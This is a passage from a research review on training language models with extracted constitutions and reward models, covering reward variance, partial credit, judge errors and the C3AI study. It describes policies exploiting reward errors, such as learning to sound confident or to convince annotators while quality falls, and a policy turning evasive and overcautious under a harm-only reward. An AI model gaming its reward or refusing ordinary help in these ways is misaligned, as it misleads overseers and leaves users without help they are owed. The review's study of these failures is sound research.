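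The model with the perfect ranking and compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. In the first couple of epochs, one imperfect model raised it more than ArmoRM's own scores did. That lead was temporary, because with longer training on an imperfect reward, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on dataset answers. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations rest on a few reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and uninformative, so the negative correlation with accuracy means little. With a smaller policy, Pythia-1B, the correlation was 0.41 for variance alone and 0.89 for the average. These results suggest that a reward model needs both variance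 and accuracy to provide a good training signal.

Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², so Razin and colleagues normalised each reward model to remove differences in overall scale. They subtracted its mean and divided by its standard deviation over 5,000 answers, ten to each of 500 prompts. A normalised model can still give answers to the same prompt very similar rewards, because that standard deviation also includes differences between prompts. The model may rate all answers to one prompt high and all answers to another low, yet barely separate the answers to either. The results held under a second way of normalising. Scaling the rewards up did not change the trends in preliminary runs either, and Razin and colleagues point out that it also amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient.

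They then tried four publicly available reward models on several policies from the Pythia and Llama families. The most effective reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four had the highest variance on every policy and, as expected, produced the largest gain in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise accordingly.

### Four answers that each satisfy nine rules out of ten

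Reward variance matters most for a constitution when a judge scores each answer on its own, as in AutoRule. Suppose a constitution has ten rules and the policy gives four answers about the deposit. One leaves out the deadline, one doesn't mention that the law varies by place, one is too long, and one cites a statute that does not exist. Each answer breaks one rule and satisfies nine, so on AutoRule's scale each earns 10 × 0.9 − 7.5 = 1.5. Because every reward equals the average, the policy learns nothing from the prompt, even though the invented statute would matter a good deal to the tenant.

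The same ten rules could still rank the answers in a human preference dataset very well. The two answers in a pair often come from different models, so a good answer that satisfies nine rules may be paired with a poor one that satisfies five. Reconstruction accuracy on such pairs could be close to 100% even if the constitution provides no useful training signal for a policy that already gives good answers.

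Ties become more common as the policy improves. If an answer has an independent 70% chance of passing each rule, four answers all get the same score about 1% of the time. This rises to 14% when the chance of passing is 95%, and to 67% when it is 99%. A fixed constitution therefore provides less training signal as the policy gets better at following it.

Researchers have met this problem with rubrics, which are lists of criteria, usually written for a single prompt, that a judge checks one by one. GRPO, a common policy gradient method, compares each answer with others to the same prompt, so a group of answers that all receive the same score contributes no gradient, even if the score is high. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) tracks how often this happens during training. The cause was nearly always a rubric whose criteria every answer now satisfied, and almost never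 one that rejected every answer.

One remedy is to narrow the criteria. When all answers pass a criterion in *RuACT* (2026), a model proposes narrower versions, and the system keeps up to three that some of the current answers pass and others fail. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) instead adapts the prompts to the policy. A constitution extracted once from a fixed dataset has no mechanism for adapting to the policy, though a developer could extract a new one from the policy's later answers.

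Ties matter less in some set-ups. AutoRule adds the score of a learned reward model, which can separate answers that the rules cannot. A judge that compares two answers can also prefer one when their rule counts are equal. The theorems concern policy gradient methods, and Razin and colleagues leave DPO and related methods to future work. In DPO, a near-tie would cause a different problem, because a judge that has to choose would produce a more or less arbitrary label and the policy would train on it.

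### Easy rules and hard rules

Scoring an answer by the fraction of rules it satisfies gives partial credit. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that this helps early in training, when few answers satisfy every rule and a reward for complete success would rarely distinguish between them. But Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that partial credit can also trap a policy.

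They analyse a simplified policy in which each answer y has a logit, a number that determines its probability. If the answers share no features, training changes the logit at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

so an answer's influence depends on how common it is as well as how good it is. Say the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and all the rest get −1. The average reward is about −0.64. The mediocre answer then receives a push about 175 times as strong as the best one, and it draws in probability until the policy produces little else. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay before the policy reaches the best answer can be arbitrarily long. If the reward wrongly treats the mediocre answer as bad, the policy goes to the best one directly. The error lowers accuracy and speeds up learning.

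Other errors hardly affect training, such as a wrong reward for an answer the policy almost never gives. Ranking accuracy counts every error equally, which is one reason it is a weak predictor of training results.

In the experiment closest to a constitution, Shang and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, prompts with two formal constraints each. One reward gave partial credit of 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, and the other gave credit only for satisfying both. When the model already satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, whereas the stricter reward could teach it both. When the two were about equally difficult, both rewards tended to work. They also found cases with unequally difficult constraints in which partial credit succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

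By analogy, a policy trained on "be concise" and "say where the law varies" might learn only to be concise. Reconstruction accuracy would not reveal this, because it doesn't measure which principles are easy for the policy to learn.

### From accuracy to policy quality, 2024 to 2026

Two studies from 2024 were the first to directly test the assumption that a more accurate reward model produces a better policy. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, each with a different share of labels flipped at random. Each model in turn served as the "true" reward, with the other nine as imperfect substitutes. The researchers then compared policies optimised for each substitute with one optimised for the "true" reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 with best-of-N sampling, which draws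 several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, and 0.61 with the policy gradient method PPO. The researchers call this relationship weak, which understates it, but reward models of similar accuracy did lead to policies of quite different quality.

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) reported that the best policies came from moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. They suspect overfitting. Their experiments trained T5 models, which are small by current standards, to write long answers to factual questions, with separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness.

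This evidence is limited. The reward models differed in accuracy because they had trained for different lengths of time (from 2 to 1,256 steps for factuality), so the effect of accuracy is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that changes during training. Their accuracies also covered a narrow range, 64% to 77% for factuality. The three reward models that graded the finished policies were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best ones used to train the policies.

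Later work mostly confirms that the link between predictive accuracy and training results is loose, but it does not reproduce the paradox. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-N sampling across 113 reward models. *RewardBench 2* also tested 17 reward models in PPO. The weakest gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores from about 50 up to 68 gave similarly good ones, roughly level with a DPO model trained on the same preference data. Even with top-scoring reward models, performance fell sharply when the reward model had been built from a different starting model than the policy (even a close relative) or had been trained on different prompts.

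Shang and colleagues used 13 reward models to train four policies. They tried a version of accuracy that ignores errors on answers scoring below the policy's current average, since those errors rarely do harm. This version usually predicted the policies' gains better than plain accuracy did, but its correlation with the gains stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the study most relevant to constitutions because it concerns judges that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of these judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had almost the same accuracy on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7% on the first). Each was then used to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, in a separate run. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

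| Study | How the reward was used | Reward models or judges | Correlation of accuracy with the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wen and colleagues | Best-of-N | 10 | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | PPO | 10 | 0.61 |
| *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-N | 113 | 0.87 |
| Shang and colleagues | Policy gradient, four policies | 13 | below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| Lai and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, one policy | a handful | 0.22 to 0.38 |

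The studies use different correlation measures and different ranges of accuracy, so their figures are not strictly comparable. Still, a reward model's accuracy predicts how well it selects among finished answers much better than it predicts how well training on it works. If constitutions behave the same way, high reconstruction accuracy is a good reason to use one to choose among a model's answers, but a weaker reason to train on it.

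### Principles that go with preference but do not cause it

Training also changes the answers to which the constitution is applied. Over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score on a proxy for quality keeps rising while quality itself stalls or falls. Wen and colleagues start from the mildest case, in which the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise. An answer with a very high score then owes it partly to quality and partly to luck. If the true reward and the noise are normally distributed, with variances σ_r² and σ², then on average only a fraction σ_r²/(σ_r² + σ²) of an answer's lead over the average score comes from true reward.

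That fraction is sin²(π(a − ½)), where a is the accuracy. At 75% accuracy, half of the lead is real. At 60.75%, roughly what extracted constitutions reached on the harmlessness pairs, 11% is. Choosing higher-scoring answers still never makes quality worse on average, but quality improves less than the scores suggest. Wen and colleagues saw this pattern with some pairs of reward models, but with other pairs of similar accuracy the true reward fell.

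Errors in the training signal lower quality only if the policy can exploit them. Such errors are likely when a principle describes something that correlates with preference but isn't the reason for it. For example, "Choose the shorter response" predicts labels well in a dataset where the preferred, practical answers happen to be short. But training on that principle does nothing to preserve the correlation, and the easiest way for the policy to shorten a response is to leave out the practical steps.

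In an example from Lai and colleagues, a judge compares two answers to a user who writes that a presentation went terribly. The judge correctly prefers the kind answer to the clinical one, but gives the kind answer's bulleted list as its reason. Although the label is right, a policy trained by this judge will learn to write lists.

They call this spurious correctness. To measure how often it happens, they had Google's Gemini-3-Pro write a reference reason for each pair and check the judge's reason against it. On the three benchmarks, 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B. A score that counts a choice only when the label and the reason are both right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policy. That correlation is high, but it comes from a few judges, several of them the team's own, and one collapsed run may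 account for much of it. The measure also depends on Gemini's reasons being correct, and a judge's written reason may not be what determined its choice.

The training experiment is better evidence. Lai and colleagues trained one version of each judge to get the label right and another to get both the label and the reason right. The starting policy averaged 53.9 across eight benchmarks. After training with the 14-billion-parameter judge, it averaged 59.4 with the label-only version and 61.7 with the version trained on both. Training the 8-billion-parameter judge on labels alone raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it scored slightly lower than one trained with the judge before this training (57.6 against 58.1).

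ICAI also selects principles by whether they reproduce labels, without checking whether they give good reasons for those labels. A person who reads the constitution before training can easily spot and delete a bad principle, such as one that prefers bulleted lists. A judge without a constitution is harder to correct because it may give a different bad reason for every pair.

### Answers unlike those in the dataset

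Training gradually moves the policy away from the kinds of answers its reward model scores reliably. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a toy problem in which an action is a point in a square. The reward model is accurate near the initial policy, but its accuracy drops as the policy moves, and the true reward rises at first and then falls. Retraining the reward model with more weight on points near the current policy restores its accuracy there, and after three rounds the policy is close to the best possible.

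Razin and colleagues' table shows a similar gap in language models. The reward model trained only on dataset answers ranked 76.2% of dataset pairs correctly but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy itself. Reward models with this profile gave a poor training signal and tended to cause over-optimisation. Wen and colleagues, however, found that accuracy on answers from the model about to be trained did not consistently predict the outcome better than accuracy on the original benchmark answers. For PPO, testing on pairs of one very good and one middling answer helped more, since these resemble the choices that matter late in training.

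A written principle may generalize to new answers better than a reward model does, because a principle such as "gives steps the reader can take" keeps much the same meaning and a capable judge can apply it. That is plausible, but none of these studies tests it. But the extraction step can only find principles that separate answers in the dataset. If none of those answers cites an invented statute, the extraction step won't find a principle against it, and a policy rewarded for specific, practical advice may start inventing statutes.

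### Judge errors and noisy labels

The judge sometimes misapplies even good principles. *MetaRubric* (2026) examines an error called vacuous credit, in which the judge marks a criterion as fulfilled although the answer lacks the required evidence. The test is to remove the required evidence from an answer and check whether the judge still gives credit. Rewarding answers that lack this evidence during training makes the model more likely to produce them.

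How much harm errors do depends on whether they are random. Count each label as +1 if it favours the answer that people really prefer and −1 if it doesn't. If a judge agrees with people on a share a of pairs and errs at random on the rest, wrong labels cancel part of the right ones, and whatever the labels have to teach shrinks by a factor of

$$a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$$

The noise per label stays about the same. Since averaging over n labels reduces noise only by a factor of √n, making up for the weaker signal takes about 1/(2a − 1)² times as many pairs. (This is an approximation, and works best when each label by itself reveals little.)

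| Agreement with people | Remaining signal, 2a − 1 | Pairs needed to match 10,000 error-free labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0.80 | about 16,000 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 40,000 |
| 60.75% | 0.215 | about 216,000 |

A judge with 75% accuracy thus needs 4 times as many pairs as a perfect judge, and one with 60.75% accuracy needs about 22 times as many. That may be affordable, because a judge labels pairs far more cheaply than people do. If its errors are purely random, a constitution of modest accuracy could in principle train as good a policy as perfect labels would, given enough prompts.

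Some judge error is random, such as the roughly one judgement in five that changed when Clifford and colleagues asked the same model twice. Asking several times would average this error out. *Rubric-Grounded RL* makes the related point that if a judge's errors on ten equally weighted criteria are independent, much of the noise cancels within a single score.

Unlike random errors, systematic errors don't cancel out over many labels. Suppose two judges each mislabel 25 of 100 pairs, one at random and the other only where the rejected answer sounds more confident. Both have 75% agreement, but a policy trained on a million labels from the second judge will learn to sound confident, and more labels will reinforce this. Averaging the judge's ratings over ten criteria doesn't help either if confident prose sways it on all of them.

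Reconstruction accuracy does not distinguish between these judges, and some evidence suggests that judges using extracted constitutions are closer to the second. The judge given only the rules about cats and colours still beat chance on the harmlessness pairs, so it must have been relying on its own preferences. Where those preferences differ from people's, they are likely to differ in the same direction each time. The factor of 22 is therefore best read as the penalty in a favourable case.

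### If the annotators are wrong

These calculations treat the human labels as correct, but they are sometimes wrong. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which a policy was trained on human preferences. Its performance as judged by human evaluators rose by 9.4, while its actual performance fell by 1.8. The policy had become better at convincing people, and a constitution that perfectly reproduced those people's choices would have rewarded it for that.

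When annotators make mistakes, a good judge may have low reconstruction accuracy. Suppose each pair has a right answer, annotators pick it 75% of the time, and the judge picks it 90% of the time, with independent errors. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 70% of the time. The judge's reconstruction accuracy is therefore only 70%, even though its labels are much more accurate than the annotators'. By the formula above, the judge's labels require about 1.6 times as many pairs as error-free labels would, and the annotators' labels require 4 times as many.

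In that case, training on the constitution would beat training on the raw data, even though both come from the same fallible annotators. The constitution would have to capture what the annotators' choices have in common and leave out their individual mistakes. If the annotators share a bias, such as the dislike of refusals in Chatbot Arena, extraction is likely to turn it into a principle, which the judge will then apply more consistently than the annotators did.

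## A fine-tuning experiment with selected principles: the C3AI study

The reward-model experiments don't show what happens when someone trains a policy on written principles. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko and colleagues measured how well 185 principles predict human choices, fine-tuned two models on constitutions, and then checked the models' quality and how closely they followed each principle. The kinds of principle that agreed best with human choices were the ones the trained models followed worst.

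### 185 principles and 333,000 judgements

The researchers began with 495 statements about how an AI should behave or what people value. Their sources included Anthropic's constitution for its assistant Claude, the "good for humanity" principles of Kundu and colleagues, a public consultation in the United States, and a psychological theory of basic human values. They trimmed the list and added three generic principles, such as "Choose the response that provides the better answer", for a total of 185. A language model reworded the statements into the "Choose the response that..." form, and the researchers corrected about one in nine by hand.

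The human choices came from 1,800 conversations in five preference datasets. Some concern harmlessness, some helpfulness (including Reddit threads, where votes show which reply people liked better), and some are general chat. A small open model, Llama-3-8B, chose between the two answers in every conversation under every principle, making 333,000 judgements in total.

On average, the judge's choice matched the human choice 57.8% of the time (56.4% on harmlessness, 58.6% on helpfulness and 58.5% on general chat). The principles fell in a fairly narrow range, from 51.1% for the worst, which asks for the response least intended to build a relationship with the user, to 62.5% for the best.

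The best principle asks for the response that helps users take care of people they are close to, and the next two also concern the user's loved ones. This is odd, because few people asking about physics or baking on Reddit are likely to have chosen answers on that basis. On the helpfulness conversations, the generic principle about the better answer was the most accurate, at 68.5%. It is essentially the default judge that Findeis and colleagues used as a baseline.

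Where a principle had no bearing on the question, Llama-3-8B probably chose by its own preferences, as the judge in Henneking and Beger's control seems to have done. A check of the judge by Kyrychenko and colleagues supports this. They wrote 50 examples, each with one answer that fits a given principle and one that does not. Llama-3-8B picked the fitting answer 90.0% of the time when given the right principle, and 77.1% of the time when given a principle written for a different question. Kyrychenko and colleagues attribute the second figure to principles that also apply to other questions. But it could equally mean that the fitting answers were simply better, and that the right principle added only 13 points to the rate at which the judge would have picked them anyway.

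### Positive and negative wording

Two of the researchers labelled each principle as positive (what a response should contain) or negative (what it should avoid). They also labelled whether it describes a trait, such as reliability, or a behaviour, such as not giving advice. A logistic regression then estimated how these features change the odds that the judge's choice matches the human one.

The odds ratio for positive wording was 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 1.32). The paper describes this as a match being "27% more likely", which confuses odds with probability. Odds are the probability of a match divided by the probability of a mismatch. If a negative principle matches people 57% of the time, its odds are 0.57/0.43, or about 1.33. Multiplying by 1.27 gives odds of 1.68, or a probability of 63%. Positive wording is then associated with a gain of about 6 percentage points, whereas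 a 27% increase in probability would bring the match rate to 72%.

The difference between traits and behaviours is even smaller. An odds ratio of 0.95 lowers a 58% match rate by about one point, which is too little to guide anyone writing a constitution.

Even the 6 points may not come from the wording. Kyrychenko and colleagues compared different principles, some framed positively and some negatively, rather than the same principle worded both ways, as their example of "most reliable" and "least unreliable" might suggest. Many of the negative principles tell the assistant to avoid giving medical advice, implying that it has feelings, or wanting power, which matter in few conversations. The positive ones include most of the broad human values. Content and wording therefore vary together, and the regression on framing does not separate them. The labels also involved some judgement. The researchers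 counted a principle favouring "control or dominance over people and resources" as negative, although it describes what to choose, not what to avoid.

A similar regression compared six groups of principles found by a clustering method. Principles about ethics, freedoms and rights did best, with an odds ratio of 1.86 relative to random guessing. Those about AI neutrality, cautious content and cultural sensitivity did worst, with 1.39. If random guessing has even odds, these ratios correspond to match rates of 65% and 58% for a typical conversation. These are higher than the overall match rates because the regression allows for some conversations being harder than others. Even the best single principle matched people on only 62.5% of conversations overall. The true gap between the two groups is probably a few percentage points. Both groups consist mainly of principles from Anthropic's constitution.

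### How Exploratory Graph Analysis chose 15 principles

The clustering method is Exploratory Graph Analysis (EGA). Psychologists use it to find which questions in a questionnaire measure the same thing. Here the principles serve as the questions and the conversations as the respondents.

The method starts from a table with one row per conversation and one column per principle. A cell contains 1 if the judge, following that principle, picked the answer that people preferred, and 0 if it picked the other one. Similar columns are correlated. Suppose "polite" and "respectful" lead the judge to the same answer on 95 of 100 pairs, while "gives no medical advice" matches each of them on 52. If every column has about as many ones as zeros, the correlations are 0.90 and 0.04. The method then builds a graph in which each principle is a point and thicker lines join more strongly correlated principles.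 An algorithm looks for groups of points that are more strongly linked to one another than to the rest. The researchers repeated this on 500 resampled datasets to see which groupings were stable.

To shorten a constitution, C3AI first removed principles that largely duplicated others, dropping one of "polite" and "respectful", for example. It then kept those that landed in the same group in more than 90% of the resampled runs and had at least moderately strong links within the graph. This reduced the 185 principles to 14. Applying the same procedure to the 58 principles from Anthropic's constitution and 300 harmlessness conversations left 15 principles.

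None of these criteria measures whether a principle agrees with human choices. The human labels hardly affect the result, because two principles that pick the same answer receive the same digit in that row, whichever answer people preferred. Kyrychenko and colleagues present this as an advantage, since the method also works on unlabelled pairs. But it means the 15 principles were not selected for predicting preferences, and the study never trained a model on principles that were.

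The 14 principles chosen from the full list show that the method can select questionable ones. One favours the response that gives users the power to make other people do what they want, and another supports users in taking risks that make life exciting. Both met the criteria of being stable and distinct. Nobody trained a model on that list, and a human reviewer would presumably have removed the principle about power over other people.

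### Training on 58 principles and on 15

For the training experiment, the team used 11,230 conversations from the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF. They had the answers relabelled under principles drawn at random from a constitution, then trained on the new labels with ORPO. One model learned from all 58 principles and the other from the 15. The baseline was OrpoLlama-3-8B, a version of Llama-3-8B already trained with ORPO but not on a constitution.

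All three models answered 300 prompts from the same dataset's test set. Llama-3-8B then compared each trained model's answers with the baseline's, once for every principle. The paper lists the ten principles with the highest win rates and the ten with the lowest. Here is a selection, with the wording shortened:

| Choose the response that … | Group | Framing | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 | One of the 15? |
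| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is least threatening or aggressive | harm minimisation | negative | 62.7% | 63.3% | yes |
| gives no impression of medical authority | neutrality and caution | negative | 62.0% | 63.3% | no |
| makes the fewest assumptions about the user | neutrality and caution | negative | 60.3% | 64.3% | no |
| shows less desire for power | neutrality and caution | negative | 57.7% | 60.0% | no |
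| is most harmless, helpful and honest | ethics and rights | positive | 57.7% | 58.0% | no |
| *average of all 58 principles* | | | 45.5% | 45.9% | |
| is least racist, sexist or discriminatory | neutrality and caution | negative | 34.7% | 33.0% | no |
| respects the user's rights to work, rest and education | ethics and rights | positive | 34.3% | 30.7% | no |
| is most helpful, honest and harmless | ethics and rights | positive | 33.7% | 32.0% | no |
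| recognises a right to universal equality | ethics and rights | positive | 28.7% | 25.0% | yes |
| is friendly and socially acceptable | ethics and rights | positive | 25.7% | 23.3% | no |
| puts humanity before the assistant's interests | human safety | positive | 24.7% | 24.3% | yes |
| shows ethical awareness without condescension | ethics and rights | negative | 23.3% | 21.0% | yes |

On average, the judge found that the baseline followed the constitution slightly better than the models trained on it. All 58 win rates come from the same 300 pairs of answers, so the margin of error on the average could be as large as 6 points. The safest reading is that training did not improve adherence overall.

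Training on a principle also made little difference to how well the model followed it. Each principle was applied to about 190 training pairs in the 58-principle constitution and about 750 in the 15-principle one. Among the 20 principles in the published list, win rates for those in the short constitution were only about 1 point higher with 15 principles than with 58, and win rates for those left out stayed level. The win rate for recognition of universal equality fell from 28.7% to 25.0% despite four times as many pairs, while the one for caution about medical advice rose slightly, although the short constitution does not contain that principle. With 300 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, so most of these changes could be chance. Both models seem to have shifted in the same general direction, largely regardless of which principles they trained on.

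The safety results look much better. Kyrychenko and colleagues used a public benchmark that measures resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training), refusal of harmful requests, and exaggerated safety (refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous). They also tested general knowledge with MMLU and school mathematics with GSM8K.

| Test | Baseline | Trained on 58 | Trained on 15 |
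| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak resistance | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Refusing misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| MMLU | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| GSM8K | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

Both models became safer without refusing more harmless requests, and neither lost knowledge or mathematical ability. The 15 principles did at least as well as the 58 on most of these tests, and a shorter list is easier to read and maintain. But the paper reports only one model per constitution, and none trained on 15 randomly chosen principles, so the 15-principle model's lead on jailbreaks could come from the selection, from having fewer principles, or from luck.

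It is also unclear how much the principles contributed to the safety gains. The judge's choices under the 185 principles matched human labels only 56.4% of the time on harmlessness conversations. If the training labels were about as accurate, and their errors were random, the 11,230 pairs would carry about as much information on human preferences as 180 error-free ones. That is very little information to produce such an improvement. Much of the improvement may come from what Llama-3-8B had already learned about harm. Much may also come from ORPO's imitation of the preferred answers, which teaches the model something even when the label is arbitrary. A run in which the judge labeled the pairs without a constitution would help to separate these effects from that of the principles.

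HH-RLHF comes with human labels, so the team could also have trained a third model on those, but neither the main text nor the appendix reports one. C3AI therefore shows that two models trained with constitutions were safer than one without, but not whether a model trained on the human labels would have done better.

### Explaining the reversal

Kyrychenko and colleagues focus on the contrast between the two halves of the study. Principles on ethics and rights matched human choices best but account for six of the ten lowest win rates, while those on neutrality and caution matched worst but account for eight of the ten highest. For example, the principle on caution about medical advice matched human choices in only 51.3% of conversations, close to chance, but has one of the highest win rates.

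The researchers suggest that models follow clear rules about actions well but abstract ideals badly because they lack the human ability to adjust for context and intent. This is plausible, but it does not fit the results very well. If a model simply fails to learn a principle, its answers should be about as good on that principle as the baseline's, and the win rate should be near 50%. A rate of 23% means that training made the answers worse on that principle, and the difficulty of learning it cannot explain a loss of this size.

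The framing pattern also has exceptions. Eight of the ten highest win rates belong to negative principles and eight of the ten lowest to positive ones, but the researchers classed the principle with the lowest win rate as negative. The paper calls it "Ethical Sensitivity", and it requires moral awareness without condescension. The principle against racism and sexism is negative and reasonably concrete, yet its win rate is only about a third.

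Two of the positive principles are almost identical. Under one, the judge picks the response that is most harmless, helpful and honest, and under the other, the response that is most helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on 58 principles won 57.7% of comparisons under the first and 33.7% under the second. The answers and the judge were the same, so changing the order of three adjectives changed the verdict on at least 72 of the 300 prompts. Framing cannot explain the difference, since both principles are positive and both belong to the group on ethics and rights. Perhaps Llama-3-8B gives most weight to the first adjective, and the trained models had become more harmless but less helpful.

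That would explain much of the table. The principles with high win rates are mostly about leaving something out of a response, such as aggression, medical authority, assumptions or a wish for power, so a short, guarded answer satisfies them. The principles with low win rates mostly require adding something, such as friendliness or an explicit regard for equality. All the training conversations came from the harmlessness half of the dataset, where people were trying to provoke harmful answers, rather than the helpfulness half. The paper doesn't report the length or tone of the trained models' answers, which would make this explanation easy to check. The fall in exaggerated safety is evidence against the simplest version of it, that the models just refused more often.

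The judge's own preferences may explain the results in both halves, since they decide a comparison when the principle is too broad to settle it. In the first half, these preferences would match human choices fairly often, so broad principles would score well. In the second half, they would favour the baseline if training had made the models' answers less appealing overall, so the same principles would score badly. Training could have had this effect because the models learned to imitate answers from Anthropic's early assistants of around 2022. If this explanation is right, the reversal has little to do with how easily a model can learn a positive principle.

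The design makes it hard to choose between these explanations. Llama-3-8B was the judge in both halves of the study, and the models it judged are variants of Llama-3-8B. The agreement figures also come from a mixture of helpfulness, harmlessness and general conversations, while the win rates come from harmlessness prompts alone. The difference in prompts can't be the whole explanation, because respect for the user's rights had some of the highest agreement with people's preferences on harmlessness conversations (61.6%), but its win rate was only 34.3%. A cleaner test would compare agreement and win rate for all 58 principles on the same prompts, with a stronger model or people as judges.

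Relabelling, which adds no new text to the training data, would also hurt some principles more than others. If one answer refuses to help with a burglary and the other gives half-hearted tips, the principle about universal equality fits neither, so its label is close to arbitrary. A principle about avoiding something can nearly always separate two answers, because one of them usually has less of it. Kyrychenko and colleagues list the lack of revision among their study's limitations.

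### General principles and model size

The models in C3AI had only 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and larger models may cope better with abstract principles. Kundu and colleagues tested this in 2023. They wanted reward models to penalise an assistant for stating a desire for power, self-preservation or self-replication, for seeking risks, or for insisting on an identity of its own. They trained one reward model using four principles against each of these traits, and another using nine principles that all amount to preferring what is good for humanity. Both learned from the same questions and pairs of answers, labelled by the same feedback model, so only the constitution differed.

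At 175 billion parameters, the reward model trained on general principles came close to the one trained on specific principles for several of the traits. It was weak on insistence on a separate identity, preferring the safer answer only about 60% of the time, perhaps because that trait has no obvious connection with the good of humanity. Smaller versions, from 6.4 to 52 billion parameters, mostly failed to recognise the traits, and performance jumped between 52 and 175 billion. Models trained on the specific principles showed a similar jump, but the 52-billion-parameter version could already detect the simpler traits, such as a desire for power. Even fairly small reward models learned to detect ordinary harmfulness from the general principles.

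The researchers then trained policies with a 175-billion-parameter reward model, which had been trained on general principles and a broader set of questions. The first policy, which had no other reward, became as harmless over about 250 steps as a policy trained on specific principles against harmful answers. It then became evasive, recommending a human expert when asked for advice, and crowdworkers found it less and less helpful. For the second policy, the reward model was also trained on human comparisons for helpfulness. This policy avoided both problems and ended up nearly as harmless and as helpful as the policy trained on specific principles. The answers of both policies trained on general principles expressed less desire for power or survival than that policy's answers did.

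So a single general idea can work as a training signal, at least with a large model and some helpfulness data, though specific principles still gave finer control over particular behaviours. The evasive policy shows that a model can become evasive when a constitution about avoiding harm provides the whole reward. C3AI's models were also trained only on harmlessness conversations.

The threshold at 175 billion parameters should not be applied directly to C3AI. Kundu and colleagues found it in reward models that had to recognise subtle traits, not in policies that had to write good answers. Developers also now train small models on far more text than they did in 2023, so parameter count is now a weaker indicator of ability, and more recent experiments with small models are better evidence.

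### Training on revisions, and training models to reason about principles

In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use critique and revision mainly while a model is answering users. The model drafts an answer with the whole constitution in its prompt and rates the draft from 1 to 5 on each principle. If any rating is below 3, it critiques the draft and then revises it. The team deliberately chose principles that developers had not already trained into these models, such as avoiding anthropocentrism or including a historical parallel from a non-Western context.

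The drafts and revisions also serve as training data. Bell and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution of 12 principles and tested it without the constitution in its prompt. GPT-4.1 rated its adherence to the constitution from 1 to 5.

| Model | Training data | Average adherence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained GPT-4.1-mini | none | 1.68 |
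| Trained with DPO | 1,364 pairs of draft and revision | 1.70 |
| Trained to imitate revisions | 1,664 revised answers | 4.60 |

The model that imitated revisions must have learned nearly all of the constitution. It averaged 4.60 out of 5 across 12 principles, a total shortfall of 4.8 points, so at most one principle could have stayed at the lowest rating. C3AI's models trained on almost seven times as many examples but showed no overall gain.

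Differences in training settings limit what the comparison between imitation and DPO can show. The DPO run used a learning-rate multiplier of 0.1 and two passes through the data, while the imitation run used a multiplier of 2 and three passes. The DPO run may have changed the model very little, and one with better settings might have changed it much more.

A high rating also doesn't show that a model understands a principle. When Bell and colleagues used the fine-tuned models in the full critique and revision procedure, the results were sometimes worse than with the ordinary model. They suspect that the fine-tuned models had learned the outward form of a good answer, such as naming the principles explicitly, so the self-check no longer detected real failures. Prompting also competes well with fine-tuning. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 4.55 before any critique with the same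 constitution in its prompt, so fine-tuning mostly just avoids the need for a longer prompt.

In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), Bell, Zhang and colleagues trained five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to reason about whichever principles they were given, rather than training them on a fixed set. The models first imitated worked examples, mostly written by GPT-4.1, that each contained a draft, a critique and a revision. Reinforcement learning then rewarded revisions that a judge preferred to the model's own draft. A further comparison with the original model's answer kept the model from writing poor drafts that would be easy to improve. Each prompt came with 8 to 15 principles from a pool of 125, so the models could not memorize a fixed set.

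On 16 principles that were not used in training, these models won between 82.5% and 94.7% of comparisons with the original models, which had the same principles in their prompts. Tulu-3-8B, which is the same size as the models in C3AI, had the highest win rate. When the original Tulu-3-8B replaced the larger model as judge during reinforcement learning, the trained model's win rate was still 89.2%. A small judge can therefore also provide a useful signal, although the worked examples still came from the larger model.

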